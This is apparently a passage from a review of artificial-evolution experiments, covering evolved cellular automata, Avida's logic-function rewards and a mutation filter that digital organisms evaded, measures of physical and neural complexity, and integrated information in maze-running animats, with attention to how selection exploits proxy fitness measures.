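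The group also gave a theoretical reason to expect good rules to have a lambda near one half. The task is symmetric between the two states, since swapping every 0 and 1 in a row reverses the right answer. Suppose a rule has a lambda of 0.25, and a random row of 149 cells contains 75 ones, a bare majority. All 128 neighbourhoods are about equally common in such a row, so after one step the share of ones is close to lambda, which leaves about 37. A correct rule must turn any row with 37 ones into all zeros, which is the wrong answer for the original row. A high lambda produces the opposite mistake. The argument is informal, and rules with a lambda some way from one half can still classify most rows correctly, but errors should increase with the distance.

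A rule designed by hand by Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin fits this reasoning, since its lambda is exactly one half. They invented it to study reliable computation rather than to find majorities, but it scored about 0.98 on the fitness function used by Mitchell and colleagues, while the best evolved rule reached 0.95.

The symmetry argument is more damaging to Packard's conclusion than the failed reproduction. If the task determines which lambda works best, the lambda of successful rules reflects the task and can't support a general claim about computation. This task was a poor test of the edge-of-chaos hypothesis, which could still be true of other tasks.

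Nobody has established why the two experiments gave different results. Packard had penalised new rules that were too similar to existing ones, but when Mitchell and colleagues added a similar penalty, the clusters did not move. They guessed that Packard had used another mechanism that he did not report. Crutchfield and colleagues later called his result an artefact of his implementation, a stronger claim than the 1993 evidence supports. Packard also did not report how well the rules at each value of lambda scored, so the rules in his clusters may not have been good at the task.

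### Expanding blocks and moving boundaries

The focus on lambda had drawn attention away from how the evolved rules worked. Crutchfield and colleagues studied this in 300 new runs, each with 100 rules, 100 generations and rows of 149 cells. Every rule has a table of 128 entries, so evolution could change what the rules did with those entries but not their structural complexity.

In 11 runs, the best rules gave the same answer for almost every row and were right half the time. In 280 runs, the best rules expanded blocks. A typical one turned the row into all zeros unless the row contained at least seven adjacent ones, in which case that block grew until it filled the row. Others did the same with blocks of zeros.

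In the remaining nine runs, the best rules compared regions of the row with one another. Such a rule first turns each neighbourhood with a clear local majority into a solid region of ones or zeros. Where a region of ones has zeros to its right, the boundary stays still. Where a region of zeros has ones to its right, a checkerboard of alternating values appears between them and spreads into both regions at equal speed. The edge crossing the smaller region reaches a stationary boundary first, and the collision eliminates that region. The larger region then competes with its next neighbour. Crutchfield and colleagues call the moving boundaries particles, because they carry information about distant parts of the row and produce a decision when they collide.

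The group compared the strategies by testing two rules of each type on random rows in which every cell was equally likely to be 0 or 1. These rows are the hardest to classify because they have nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

| Strategy | Runs (of 300) | Accuracy, 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 11 | 50.0%, 49.9% | 50.0%, 49.9% | 50.0%, 50.1% |
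| Expanding blocks | 280 | 65.6%, 64.3% | 52.3%, 51.3% | 50.4%, 50.2% |
| Moving boundaries | 9 | 77.5%, 76.6% | 74.0%, 68.7% | 72.8%, 64.1% |

Expanding blocks does well on short rows but fails on long ones because a long row almost always contains a block of ones, whichever value is in the majority. If each of *N* cells is 1 with probability *p*, the expected number of runs of at least seven ones is *m* = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *p*^7, because each run begins with a zero followed by seven ones. The chance of at least one run is about 1 − e^(−*m*). In a row of 149 cells, this chance is 60% when *p* is 0.54 and 30% when *p* is 0.46. A rule that classifies a row as mostly ones whenever it contains such a block is therefore right 60% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. The average is 65%, close to the measured figures. With 999 cells, the chances of a block rise to over 99% and 90%,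 and average accuracy falls to about 55%. Random rows of that length are usually even more closely balanced, so the measured accuracy is lower still.

The block is itself a proxy for the majority, and it works only at the row length on which the rules evolved. A block can grow without any information crossing the row.

### Why the score was a weak guide

Block-expanding rules scored higher on the fitness function than they do in the table. During evolution, Crutchfield and colleagues used rows whose share of ones was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and most such rows are easy to classify. A row of 149 cells has a 99% chance of containing a block of seven ones if three quarters of its cells are ones, and less than a 1% chance if only a quarter are. Typical block-expanding rules scored about 0.9 on the rows used during evolution and about 0.6 on evenly balanced rows.

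Among the ancestors of the best moving-boundary rule, fitness only loosely tracked the ability that the researchers wanted. Between ancestors born in generations 8 and 13, fitness rose from 0.61 to 0.82 as block expansion appeared, but accuracy on balanced rows barely changed, from 50.0% to 51.3%. Between generations 18 and 33, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 73.5%, while measured fitness went from 0.98 to 0.97, a difference well within the noise. By then the rules had so little left to gain on the easy rows that a better strategy could hardly raise the score.

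In this lineage, moving boundaries evolved out of block expansion, so the fitness function was not plainly deceptive in the sense of lowering scores along the way. Most populations, however, stopped at expanding blocks. When Mitchell and colleagues removed partial credit in a separate set of 30 runs, awarding points only for rows that ended entirely correct, essentially the same block-expanding strategies evolved.

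In the same lineage, a useless structure later acquired a use. The generation-8 ancestor already produced checkerboard patches on some rows, but when Crutchfield and colleagues altered the two table entries that sustain the patches, neither fitness nor accuracy changed. When they suppressed the checkerboard in a descendant from generation 17, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 54%. Functional complexity had increased between the two, but a catalogue of the patterns each rule could produce would not have shown this, because both rules produced the checkerboard.

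### Coevolving the test rows

Testing the rules only on balanced rows may be a poor remedy because it can make the tests too hard. Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield explain in *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata* that if the tests are too hard, all poor strategies do equally badly, so selection has no fitness differences to act on. Crutchfield and colleagues had found that evenly spread test rows and starting rules roughly halved the number of generations needed to reach high fitness. Coevolution is supposed to adjust the difficulty automatically. The rows become a second evolving population, and a row gains fitness when rules misclassify it.

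The simplest version fails because the two populations keep changing in response to each other without lasting improvement, a pattern Paredis (1997) warned of in *Coevolving Cellular Automata* as the "Red Queen". If most rows contain more zeros, rules that always answer "zeros" take over. Rows with more ones then spread because these rules misclassify them. Rules that always answer "ones" take over in turn, and the cycle repeats.

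*Coevolutionary Learning* (Juillé and Pollack, 1998) reported a large improvement from a more careful scheme that favoured rows that helped tell better rules from worse ones. The best rule correctly classified 86% of balanced rows with 149 cells and 80% of those with 999. *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces* (Wolz and de Oliveira) has since reported a few thousand rules that outperform the previous best rule.

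Juillé and Pollack credited coevolution, but their method also included resource sharing, in which a rule scores more for correctly classifying a row that few other rules get right. Werfel and colleagues separated the effects of the two in sets of 50 runs. With neither technique, 29% of runs produced a rule of at least 70% accuracy. Resource sharing raised this to 43%, and adding coevolution raised it only to 47%, so they concluded that resource sharing was the key. At a threshold of 80% accuracy, however, the figures were 6%, 10% and 27%, so coevolution seems to have mattered more for the best rules. These differences all amount to a small number of runs. The rise from 29% to 43%, for example, is seven runs. The earlier experiments reached 70% accuracy in about 3% of runs, and most of the increase to 29% presumably came from doubling the population and running for 1,000 generations instead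 of 100.

*A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, by Pagie and Mitchell, reports the strongest result for coevolution. They placed 900 rules and 900 rows on a grid, tested each rule only on the nine nearest rows, and let rules compete only with their neighbours. Moving-boundary strategies appeared in 86 of 100 runs when the rows evolved, but in only two of 100 when the experimenters drew new random rows every generation. Both versions used the grid and the same amount of testing, so these factors can't explain the difference.

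Pagie and Mitchell also identified a likely cause. While block-expanding rules dominated, the evolving rows accumulated misleading blocks, such as seven consecutive ones in a row of mostly zeros. Block expansion had been a safe strategy on random rows, which seldom contain such blocks, but it failed on the evolved ones. The grid probably matters too, because earlier work had shown that continuously mixing the two populations brings back the Red Queen cycles.

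Coevolution improved the test by breaking the correlation that the easy strategy relied on, but it also introduced a bias of its own. The rows then evolved patterns that exploited particular weaknesses in the moving-boundary rules, and Pagie and Mitchell found evidence that rules adapted to such opponents could lose some of their generality.

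## Digital organisms rewarded for logic functions

Packard and his successors scored every rule on one task, and most populations stopped at an easy strategy for it. Avida, a software platform that Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and colleagues built for evolution experiments, can reward many tasks, from easy to hard. Its programs copy themselves, as in Tierra, but they also earn extra processor time by computing logic functions. The experimenters decide which computations make a program run faster, and faster programs leave more copies, but nobody ranks the programs or picks the parents.

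### How Avida rewards computation

In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how a complex ability can evolve (*The evolutionary origin of complex features*). They wrote an ancestor with 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the genome and 35 did nothing. Each population lived on a grid with room for 3,600 programs, and each new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent. Each copied instruction had a 0.0025 probability of changing into one of the 25 other kinds. One genome copy in 20 gained an instruction, and one in 20 lost one.

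A program received processor time in proportion to its length multiplied by its merit. The length factor cancelled the basic disadvantage of being long, as Ray's size-neutral setting did in Tierra. Merit started at 1, and each logic function the program performed during its life multiplied that value.

The functions combine 32-bit strings, position by position. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, is a logic operation. It gives 0 where both input bits are 1, and 1 everywhere else. A program has to build every other function by applying nand repeatedly and moving intermediate results around. Lenski and colleagues set the reward for each function at 2^*n*, where *n* is the smallest number of nand operations that can produce it.

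| Functions | Output bit is 1 where | Nand operations | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT; NAND | the input is 0; the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND; OR_N | both are 1; the first is 1 or the second is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR; AND_N | at least one is 1; the first is 1 and the second is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR; XOR | both are 0; exactly one is 1 | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the two are equal | 5 | 32 |

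Because the rewards multiply, a program that performs all nine functions has a merit of 2^25 and runs about 33.5 million times as fast as an ancestor of the same length. It earns each reward only once, and only if all 32 output bits are correct, so an output that matches EQU in 31 bits earns no reward for it.

The group wanted to see the function EQU ("equals") evolve. Five nand operations produce it from the inputs A = 1100 and B = 1010 (shortened here to four bits) as follows.

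| Step | Operation | Result | Same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nand B | 0111 | NAND |
| 2 | A nand step 1 | 1011 | OR_N |
| 3 | B nand step 1 | 1101 | OR_N |
| 4 | step 2 nand step 3 | 0110 | XOR |
| 5 | step 4 nand step 4 | 1001 | EQU |

Every intermediate result on this route is the output of another rewarded function, so a program that stops at step 1, 2 or 4 and outputs the result already runs faster. The shortest EQU program the group could write by hand still took 19 instructions, mostly to fetch inputs and store results, and it could not copy itself.

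### Populations with and without intermediate rewards

Of 50 populations that evolved with all nine rewards, 23 acquired EQU. None of another 50 populations rewarded only for EQU acquired it, even though they tested more genotypes, about 21.5 million each on average compared with 12.2 million in the first group. They tested more because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. Both figures are tiny compared with the roughly 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of 50 instructions.

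EQU could still evolve without intermediate rewards, even though it did not in any of the 50 populations. If each population had a 6% chance, all 50 would fail about one time in 20 (0.94^50 ≈ 0.05). But the 50 failures do rule out a true rate near the first group's 46%.

The reward for EQU alone matched the aim exactly, and no program could earn it by an easier trick, the way block-expanding rules had earned points for classifying rows. But every program without EQU earned nothing, so selection among them could act only on how well they copied themselves. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) had already compared such environments to Spiegelman's test tubes, where selection for replication alone shrank the genome.

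Lenski and colleagues then tested whether any of the eight simpler functions was essential for evolving EQU. They removed the reward for one or two of these functions at a time and ran ten populations under each of the 36 combinations. EQU evolved at least once under every combination and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%). The drop from the original 46% could be due to chance. In the 23 original populations that evolved EQU, the parent of the first program with EQU performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, but each function was missing from at least one of those parents.

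### A lineage that went through harmful mutations

For one of the 23 populations, the group traced the exact ancestry of the most common program at the end. It was 344 steps from the ancestor, counting only births at which a program differed from its parent. EQU first appeared at step 111. Of the steps up to that point, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

Most of the harmful mutations reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half. One damaged the copying process, and the next mutation in the lineage undid the harm. The other, at step 110, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. Only two programs ever had the resulting genotype. The mutation at step 111 created EQU and destroyed AND. In terms of merit, losing NAND halved the program's speed, gaining EQU multiplied it by 32, and losing AND divided it by 4, so the program ended up four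 times as fast as before.

The harmful mutation might have just happened to share a genome with a very beneficial one. To check, Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that performed EQU, and the program lost EQU. In that genome, the loss of NAND was necessary for EQU. The same test gave the same result in two other populations. A rule that discarded every program less fit than its parent would have blocked all three of these routes to EQU, though others might have remained.

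The group also replaced each of the 60 instructions in the first EQU program with one that does nothing. For 35 of them, the replacement destroyed EQU, and 22 of these 35 also served simpler functions. So a single mutation produced EQU, but it did so by connecting parts that selection had already preserved for other uses. Functional complexity clearly increased, and the comparison populations make it hard to attribute the increase to drift. Like all such deletion tests, this one can miss essential code that is duplicated. For this reason, the count for another evolved program was only 17, fewer than the 19 instructions in the hand-written version.

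Writing from the standpoint of population genetics, Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, found the harmful steps less surprising than Lenski and colleagues did, and roughly calculated how often such steps should succeed. Suppose a harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ and reduces fitness by a fraction *s*. Its carriers last about 1/*s* generations, during which a second, rescuing mutation arises at rate μ₂. Such pairs therefore become established at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/*s*, compared with about μ₁ for a single beneficial mutation. In Avida, the probability of a particular change at a particular place is 0.0025 ÷ 25 = 0.0001 per copy, so with *s* = 0.5 the pair is 5,000 times rarer than the single mutation. Pairs can still matter if a genome offers very many of them and the useful single mutations have run out, which Barton and Zuidema suggest may have happened. They add that most real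 organisms have much lower mutation rates at each site, so they would rarely evolve this way.

### Did the rewards build in the answer?

Many of the experiment's critics supported intelligent design, the view that natural processes cannot produce complex adaptations without a designer. One reader wrote in Discover's *Letters* (2005) that Avida's algorithms "do nothing without the creators' rewarding the desired behaviors", and that the results therefore supported design.

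Lenski and colleagues had anticipated a version of this complaint, writing that some readers might suggest they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that could be built on simpler useful ones. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions went unrewarded. Robert Pennock, a philosopher and co-author, replied to the reader in Discover that the team rewarded a function without specifying how to code it. The results support him. According to The Panda's Thumb's *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), a post on a blog that defends evolutionary biology, the 23 lineages performed EQU in 23 different ways, and none of them matched the hand-written program. An earlier post, The Panda's Thumb's *Desperately Dissing Avida* (2005), answers the claim that the programmers knew beforehand that EQU would evolve easily.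 They knew that a program for it existed, but that does not show whether mutation and selection could reach one.

The reply succeeds as a defence of Darwin's account of complex organs. The experiment tested whether selection can build a complex function when simpler ones are useful, and found that it can. But a reward table cannot show how often useful intermediates occur in nature.

The critics did, however, make a valid point for anyone designing a selection criterion. Barton and Zuidema, who did not dispute evolution, also observed that EQU depended on a series of fit steps that the reward system allowed. Lenski and colleagues knew that all nine functions could be built from one operation, and an exhaustive search had told them how many operations each function required, so they could rank the tasks by difficulty before any program evolved. They needed a list on which most entries were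 stepping stones, though the 36 reduced reward schemes show that it could have gaps, and they did not need to know the route. An experimenter who wants a simulated animal with elaborate behaviour has no equivalent of counting nand operations, and may not recognise a stepping stone when one evolves.

Designers have to get the size of intermediate rewards right, as well as their order. In Lenski and colleagues' scheme, even the easiest function doubled a program's merit. Nelson and Sanford, in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, criticised such effects as extremely large and reported that no new logic functions evolved in Avida when the fitness effects of mutations were about 0.075 or less.

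### Programs that stopped copying themselves during a test

Experimenters can also use Avida to block particular kinds of mutation, which is impossible with bacteria. In *Digital Evolution*, Richard Lenski described testing each new mutation before letting it into the population. Ofria once tried such a filter. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, includes the story.

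Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. They can do well by performing logic functions, which speeds up their copying, or by having genomes that mutations seldom damage. He wanted to study only the resistance to damage, so he tried to keep copying speed from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant into a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

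Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some mutants stopped copying when they received those numbers, so their measured speed was zero and they passed. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves faster than their parents. This required no awareness of the test, because the filter removed mutants that copied quickly in both environments and left those that did so only in the main population.

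He then gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the main population's. That helped, but speeds kept rising. Programs evolved that used the random inputs to perform a speed-boosting function only some of the time. One that performed it half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow during its test. Since the system tested a program only when it mutated, one that passed could hand the ability down to unmutated offspring without further tests.

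Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent as the experiment ran and deleting any program that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. Both earlier versions had used a brief test as a proxy for a program's speed in the population, and selection had favoured traits that made the two differ. The new rule used the speed in the population itself, which Avida could record for every program at every moment. Ofria could not have controlled complexity this way, because complexity has to be estimated.

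### Physical complexity

Adami and colleagues proposed one such estimate, physical complexity, which is the amount of information a genome holds about its environment. They estimated that *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes respiratory disease, has a physical complexity of somewhat less than a million base pairs in the nasal passages and close to zero almost everywhere else, because it cannot survive there.

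The estimate treats variation at a position in the genome as a sign that the position carries no information. If a position matters for survival, selection removes individuals with the wrong symbol there, and the survivors all have the same symbol. If the position does not matter, mutations accumulate until the population contains every possible symbol there.

Entropy measures this variation. If symbol *j* occurs at position *i* in a fraction *p_j* of the population, the entropy of the position is

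*H*(*i*) = −Σ *p_j* log *p_j*,

where the sum runs over all symbols. Taking the logarithm to the base of the number of possible symbols puts the entropy between 0, when everyone has the same symbol, and 1, when all symbols are equally common. The physical complexity of a genome of length ℓ is its length minus the summed entropies:

*C* = ℓ − Σ *H*(*i*).

Take a population of RNA molecules, which have an alphabet of four letters, with genomes only four positions long.

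| Position | Letters in the population | Entropy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all A | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | all C | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | A, C, G and U in equal shares | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | half A, half G | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The entropies add up to 1.5, so *C* = 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Structural complexity, measured by length, would be 4 both for this population and for a population of random molecules, whose physical complexity is zero.

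Adami and colleagues applied the measure to Avida populations whose genome length they fixed at 100 instructions. During one evolutionary transition, in which a new ability spread within 203 generations, their best estimate rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions. For this estimate, they tested large numbers of mutants of the dominant program, with up to eight mutations at once, because summing the entropies of individual positions ignores any dependence between them. Other ways of processing the same kind of data gave increases between 3.0 and 6.4, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

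Adami and colleagues also argued that natural selection forces physical complexity upward in a fixed environment. Once a population has settled, a mutation that destroys information lowers fitness and soon disappears, while a mutation that adds information can raise fitness and spread. Strictly, this reasoning shows only that physical complexity should not fall, and they note that simple environments produce only simple genomes. They also say that the population must be large and asexual, the environment must stay the same, and a program's fitness must depend on its own genome and not on its neighbours. Tierra's parasites and their hosts would break the last condition.

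### Criticisms of physical complexity

The method applies only to a single species in a single niche. Suppose half of a population has the genome AAAA and lives in one niche, the other half has GGGG and lives in another, and each genome is perfectly adapted to its niche. Every position then has an entropy of 0.5, and the formula gives a complexity of 2, although either half alone would score 4. Dividing a population into specialists therefore looks like a loss of information unless the experimenter analyses each group separately.

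Uniform populations cause the opposite error, a score that is too high. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, calculated the measure for Polyworld, where each run began with identical creatures. All entropies were zero at the start, so the score was extremely high, even though these creatures would have died out without evolving. Yaeger and colleagues did not think such a population should count as maximally complex, and they renamed the measure "genomic consistency". It still responded to selection, settling after the initial fall at a clearly higher level in runs with natural selection than in runs where creatures bred and died at random.

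Adami and colleagues had pointed out the same overestimate in populations grown from a single genome. It recurs after every major improvement, when the descendants of one successful program take over and even its useless instructions are briefly identical across the population. Their remedy is to wait until mutations have made the useless instructions vary, and *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences* likewise specifies measuring well away from an adaptive event. This works for an observer who can wait, but the overestimate makes the formula risky as a reward. Selecting among whole populations for high physical complexity, for example, would favour any population that stayed uniform, and a very low mutation rate would keep a population uniform without adding any information about the environment.

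According to *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025), physical complexity as Adami and Nicolas Cerf originally defined it may reflect features of the environment that have no effect on fitness. This is less of a problem for the entropy formula than for the definition, because positions stay constant in a settled population mainly when changing them does harm.

### Novelty, complexity and adaptation in one lineage

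A sound measure of functional complexity need not rise when organisms become fitter or take on new forms. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024) tracks complexity, fitness and novelty in DISHTINY, a simulation where digital cells can form multicellular groups. Cells spend a resource on reproduction, and they collect more of it in larger groups, up to 12 members. A cell can keep its offspring in its own group or expel them to found a new one. Nothing in the system rewards complexity or new body shapes.

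Moreno and colleagues evolved 40 populations for 101 three-hour periods each, and chose one for close study because its groups had grown into a distinctive lopsided shape. After each period, they took the most common genome from one of the population's two surviving strains. They judged novelty by watching videos of how the groups grew, and distinguished ten body forms. To measure adaptation, they made each genome compete against the strain's population from the previous period. To estimate complexity, they disabled instructions one at a time and counted those whose loss reduced fitness, an approach they liken to physical complexity and a measure in the MODES toolkit. They also counted the distinct inputs, outputs and messages that cells used to their advantage.

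Fitness rose significantly in 57 of the 100 comparisons, stayed about the same in 23 and fell in 20. Four genomes lost to their predecessors when the two competed alone but beat them when the second strain was present.

Complexity did not consistently change with either fitness or body form. In one period, the number of instructions that mattered for fitness rose from 11 to 27 while the body form stayed the same. When a later form appeared, the number fell from more than 30 to fewer than ten, yet one genome with that form was significantly fitter than its predecessors in every comparison. The two complexity counts also moved in opposite directions between periods 14 and 15. The genome from period 15 used 17 inputs, outputs and messages, nearly three times as many as the genome from period 14, but had 12 fewer instructions that mattered for fitness.

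Genome length would have given yet another result. It grew from 100 instructions to about 800 by period 40 and to about 1,500 after period 93, whereas the number of instructions that mattered for fitness peaked at 48 around period 39 and later declined. Part of that decline may be an artefact of the test competitions, which ran for a fixed ten minutes. The simulation slowed as the genomes grew, so later competitions covered fewer rounds of reproduction and were less sensitive to small effects.

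Moreno and colleagues showed that the three properties can diverge, but they studied only one lineage, chosen for its unusual shape, so their results cannot show how often this happens in general. Their results also show that even a proxy as direct as growth could mislead an experimenter. In their measurements, an early form filled empty space faster than anything that evolved after it, yet later genomes had replaced it in the crowded world where the lineage evolved.

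## Neural complexity as a by-product and as a target

Moreno and colleagues only measured complexity in DISHTINY, but a formula for complexity can also be used as the fitness function. Larry Yaeger, Virgil Griffith and Olaf Sporns briefly tried this in Polyworld, a simulated world of small foraging creatures. They also carefully studied how natural selection and random breeding affected the same measure.

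### A formula for neural complexity

Each agent in Polyworld moves, turns, eats, attacks and mates under the control of a neural network, which takes as input the pixels of the scene in front of the agent. The agents' bodies do not evolve, but each agent's genome specifies how many groups of neurons it has, how densely they connect and how fast the connections learn. Agents get energy from food and from killing and eating one another. Two agents reproduce if they are in the same place and both perform the mating behaviour.

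Yaeger and colleagues measured the complexity of an agent's neural activity over its whole life with the formula

*C*(*X*) = *H*(*X*) − Σ *H*(*x_i* | *X* − *x_i*).

*X* is the set of neurons, and *H*(*X*) is the entropy of their joint activity. Unlike in the formula for physical complexity, entropy here measures variation over time, in bits, so a neuron that is on half the time has an entropy of 1. *H*(*x_i* | *X* − *x_i*) is the entropy that remains in neuron *i* once the states of all the others are known. *C* is therefore the network's total entropy minus the entropy that individual neurons do not share with the rest.

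Three units that are each on half the time are enough to show how the formula behaves.

| Network | *H*(*X*) | Entropy left in each unit, given the other two | *C*(*X*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent units | 3 | 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Three copies of one unit | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Two independent units and their XOR | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

In the third network, the last unit is on when exactly one of the other two is on. Any two units are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Sporns and others designed the measure to reward networks whose parts are specialised and also work together. Independent units lack this combination because they share nothing, and copies lack it because they share everything and so are not specialised.

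The formula does not measure usefulness. *C* would still be 2 if the first two units produced random noise and no muscle ever responded to the third. The value also depends on what the agent experiences. If the agent's surroundings never changed the units' states, *C* would be zero, because the units would have no entropy to share.

### The lockstep control

Yaeger and colleagues wanted to know whether selection caused the rise in neural complexity they had seen in earlier runs. Each run began with identical agents whose brains had the minimum number of neural groups and almost the minimum number of neurons. These agents would have died out without evolving. The simulator did not rank agents with a fitness function. It kept the population within limits by making all activity use more energy when agents were numerous and less when they were scarce.

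For each normal run, the group recorded the time of every birth and death. They then repeated the run from the same starting point in what they called lockstep mode. At each recorded birth, the simulator picked two random agents as parents, and at each recorded death it killed a random agent. Agents still moved and used their brains, but how well they did so had no effect on who reproduced or died.

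A simpler control, in which agents breed at random, might differ from the original in population size or number of generations, and either could affect complexity. The lockstep run avoids this by having the same number of births and deaths as the original, at the same times. The mutation rates in the two runs can still drift apart, because they are part of the genome, and the agents see different things. Yaeger and colleagues expected these differences to average out.

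The experiment used ten pairs of runs, each 30,000 time steps long, or about 400 generations. For roughly the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose faster under natural selection than in lockstep. Complexity under selection then levelled off, while complexity in the lockstep runs kept rising and overtook it by about step 7,000. From about step 8,000 to the end, the randomly bred lockstep populations were more complex, with a mean of about 0.33 against 0.275 under selection.

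Yaeger and colleagues interpreted the early rise in complexity as selection for more capable brains in a population that could not otherwise survive. They thought it later plateaued because the agents had found a good enough way of life, after which most changes to the brain were harmful and selection removed them. Seven of the ten selected populations stayed near this modest level. Complexity rose again in the other three between step 20,000 and the end, which the group attributed to new or improved behaviours that spread quickly, though they did not describe those behaviours.

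The statistics are a little weaker than the paper suggests. At each interval, the group compared the paired runs using a t-test with a threshold of 1.833, the 5% value for a difference in a direction chosen beforehand. They used it to test for differences in both directions, which raises the significance level to 10%.

The lockstep runs also levelled off, largely because of random mutation. Their genomes started near the bottom of the possible range, and mutation moved each bit towards being on half the time. Such mixed genomes produce a level of 0.33 under Polyworld's rules for building brains. Mitchell and colleagues' randomly bred cellular automata drifted towards a lambda of one half in the same way.

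Yaeger and colleagues concluded that evolution in a single species is always driven, though not always in the same direction. This stretches McShea's term "driven", since selection that holds complexity steady produces no trend. But the control does separate two phases that the selected runs alone could not, and it shows that the level of complexity can be a poor guide to adaptation. The three populations whose complexity rose late, supposedly through better behaviour, ended at about the same value as populations in which behaviour had not affected survival. Ranked by final *C* alone, the randomly bred populations would come above most of the adapted ones.

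### Agents selected for complexity

Yaeger and Sporns had each thought, some years earlier, that selecting directly for neural complexity might speed up its evolution. Their preliminary experiments, reported in one paragraph, used the same limits on neural architecture as the other runs. Mean complexity reached about 0.9, roughly three times the level under either natural selection or random breeding. But the agents consistently evolved to spin, which Yaeger and colleagues thought would be of little value under natural selection.

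They suspected that spinning maximised the entropy and mutual information of what the agents saw. The formula makes this plausible. An agent that stands still in front of a wall has nearly constant inputs, which contribute little entropy. When it spins, the scene sweeps across its field of view, so its inputs vary widely and together, and the neurons behind them can do the same. The agent gets a high score because its surroundings are varied, without using the information.

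The paragraph leaves out almost everything needed to judge the experiment, including the number of runs, their length, the spread of the results and how the group chose parents. It also does not report a test of the explanation, such as measuring the evolved brains again while the agents stood still. Yaeger and colleagues mention earlier work by Sporns and Max Lungarella in which complexity and behaviour were directly coupled, and guess that those agents had a different range of behaviours and different sensory inputs. Selection for an information measure may therefore produce useful behaviour in some bodies and worlds and spinning in others.

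*How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) supports the general point with a better-defined comparison. Yaeger reported that neural complexity correlated well with behavioural adaptation, but only when natural selection had produced the increase in complexity. Increases from random breeding, or from a genetic algorithm that optimised complexity, did not show the same relation. *C* was thus a reasonable proxy for adapted brains as long as nobody selected on it. This looks like the extremal form of Goodhart's law in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, since a value of 0.9 is far outside the range in which anyone had seen complexity and adaptation correlate.

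### Integrated information in a maze

Other groups have looked for measures that track performance more closely. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved simulated creatures, or animats, to get through a maze, then compared their fitness with six information measures that had played no part in selection.

An animat's brain had 12 binary units: six sensors, two motors and four internal units. Its genome specified the logic gates that connected them, each with a little randomness. The maze was a series of parallel walls, each with one door in a random place. While an animat stood in a doorway, one of its sensors showed whether the next door lay to the right. The signal vanished as soon as the animat moved on, so the animat could use it only if it had evolved at least one bit of memory.

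Edlund and colleagues ran 64 populations of 300 genomes for 50,000 generations. An animat's fitness depended on how far it got in 300 time steps. The maze changed every 100 generations, so that a population could not adapt to one layout, and the group also tested the animats in ten mazes that none of them had encountered. The best lineage achieved 88% of the maximum possible fitness, close to the 93% of a controller that the researchers wrote by hand. (The randomness in the gates kept even that one from being perfect.)

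The most successful of the six measures was integrated information, written Φ. It is the amount of information that a network carries from one moment to the next beyond what its parts carry separately. To calculate it, one divides the network into parts *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, and works out

Φ = Σ *H*(*P_i* now | *P_i* next) − *H*(*X* now | *X* next).

The second term is the uncertainty about the network's present state that remains when its next state is known. The sum is the total uncertainty that remains when each part's present state is inferred only from that part's own next state. If the parts do not affect one another, the two are equal and Φ is zero.

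Suppose a network has two units and all four combinations of on and off are equally common. If each unit keeps its own value, its next state fully reveals its present state, so both terms are zero and Φ = 0. If the units swap values at every step, the pair's next state still fully reveals its present state. But each unit's next state is a copy of the other's present state and reveals nothing about its own, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty per unit, so Φ = 2. Both networks pass on 2 bits in total and differ only in whether the information crosses between units.

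A larger network can be divided into parts in many ways, and a poor choice would make almost any network look integrated. Φ is therefore defined at the division where the surplus is smallest after a correction for the sizes of the parts. Finding this division is slow, because ten units can be divided in 115,975 ways and 16 units in about ten billion. A single disconnected unit makes Φ zero for the whole network, so Edlund and colleagues used the value for the best-integrated subset, called the main complex.

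They then ranked the 64 lineages by fitness near the end of the experiment and compared this ranking with that given by each measure.

| Measure | What it quantifies | Rank correlation with fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information of the main complex | Information beyond the parts, at the weakest division | 0.937 |
| Atomic integrated information | The same surplus when every unit is a separate part | 0.784 |
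| Multi-information | How strongly the units' states depend on one another at one moment | 0.776 |
| Predictive information | What the sensors reveal about the motors one step later | 0.63 |
| Atomic synergy | Total information minus the information each unit carries alone | 0.553 |
| Total information | What the network's state reveals about its next state | 0.335 |

The low figure for total information makes sense because much of the information passed from one state to the next may be irrelevant to finding doors. Predictive information covers only the direct link from sensors to motors, so it leaves out anything the animat remembers.

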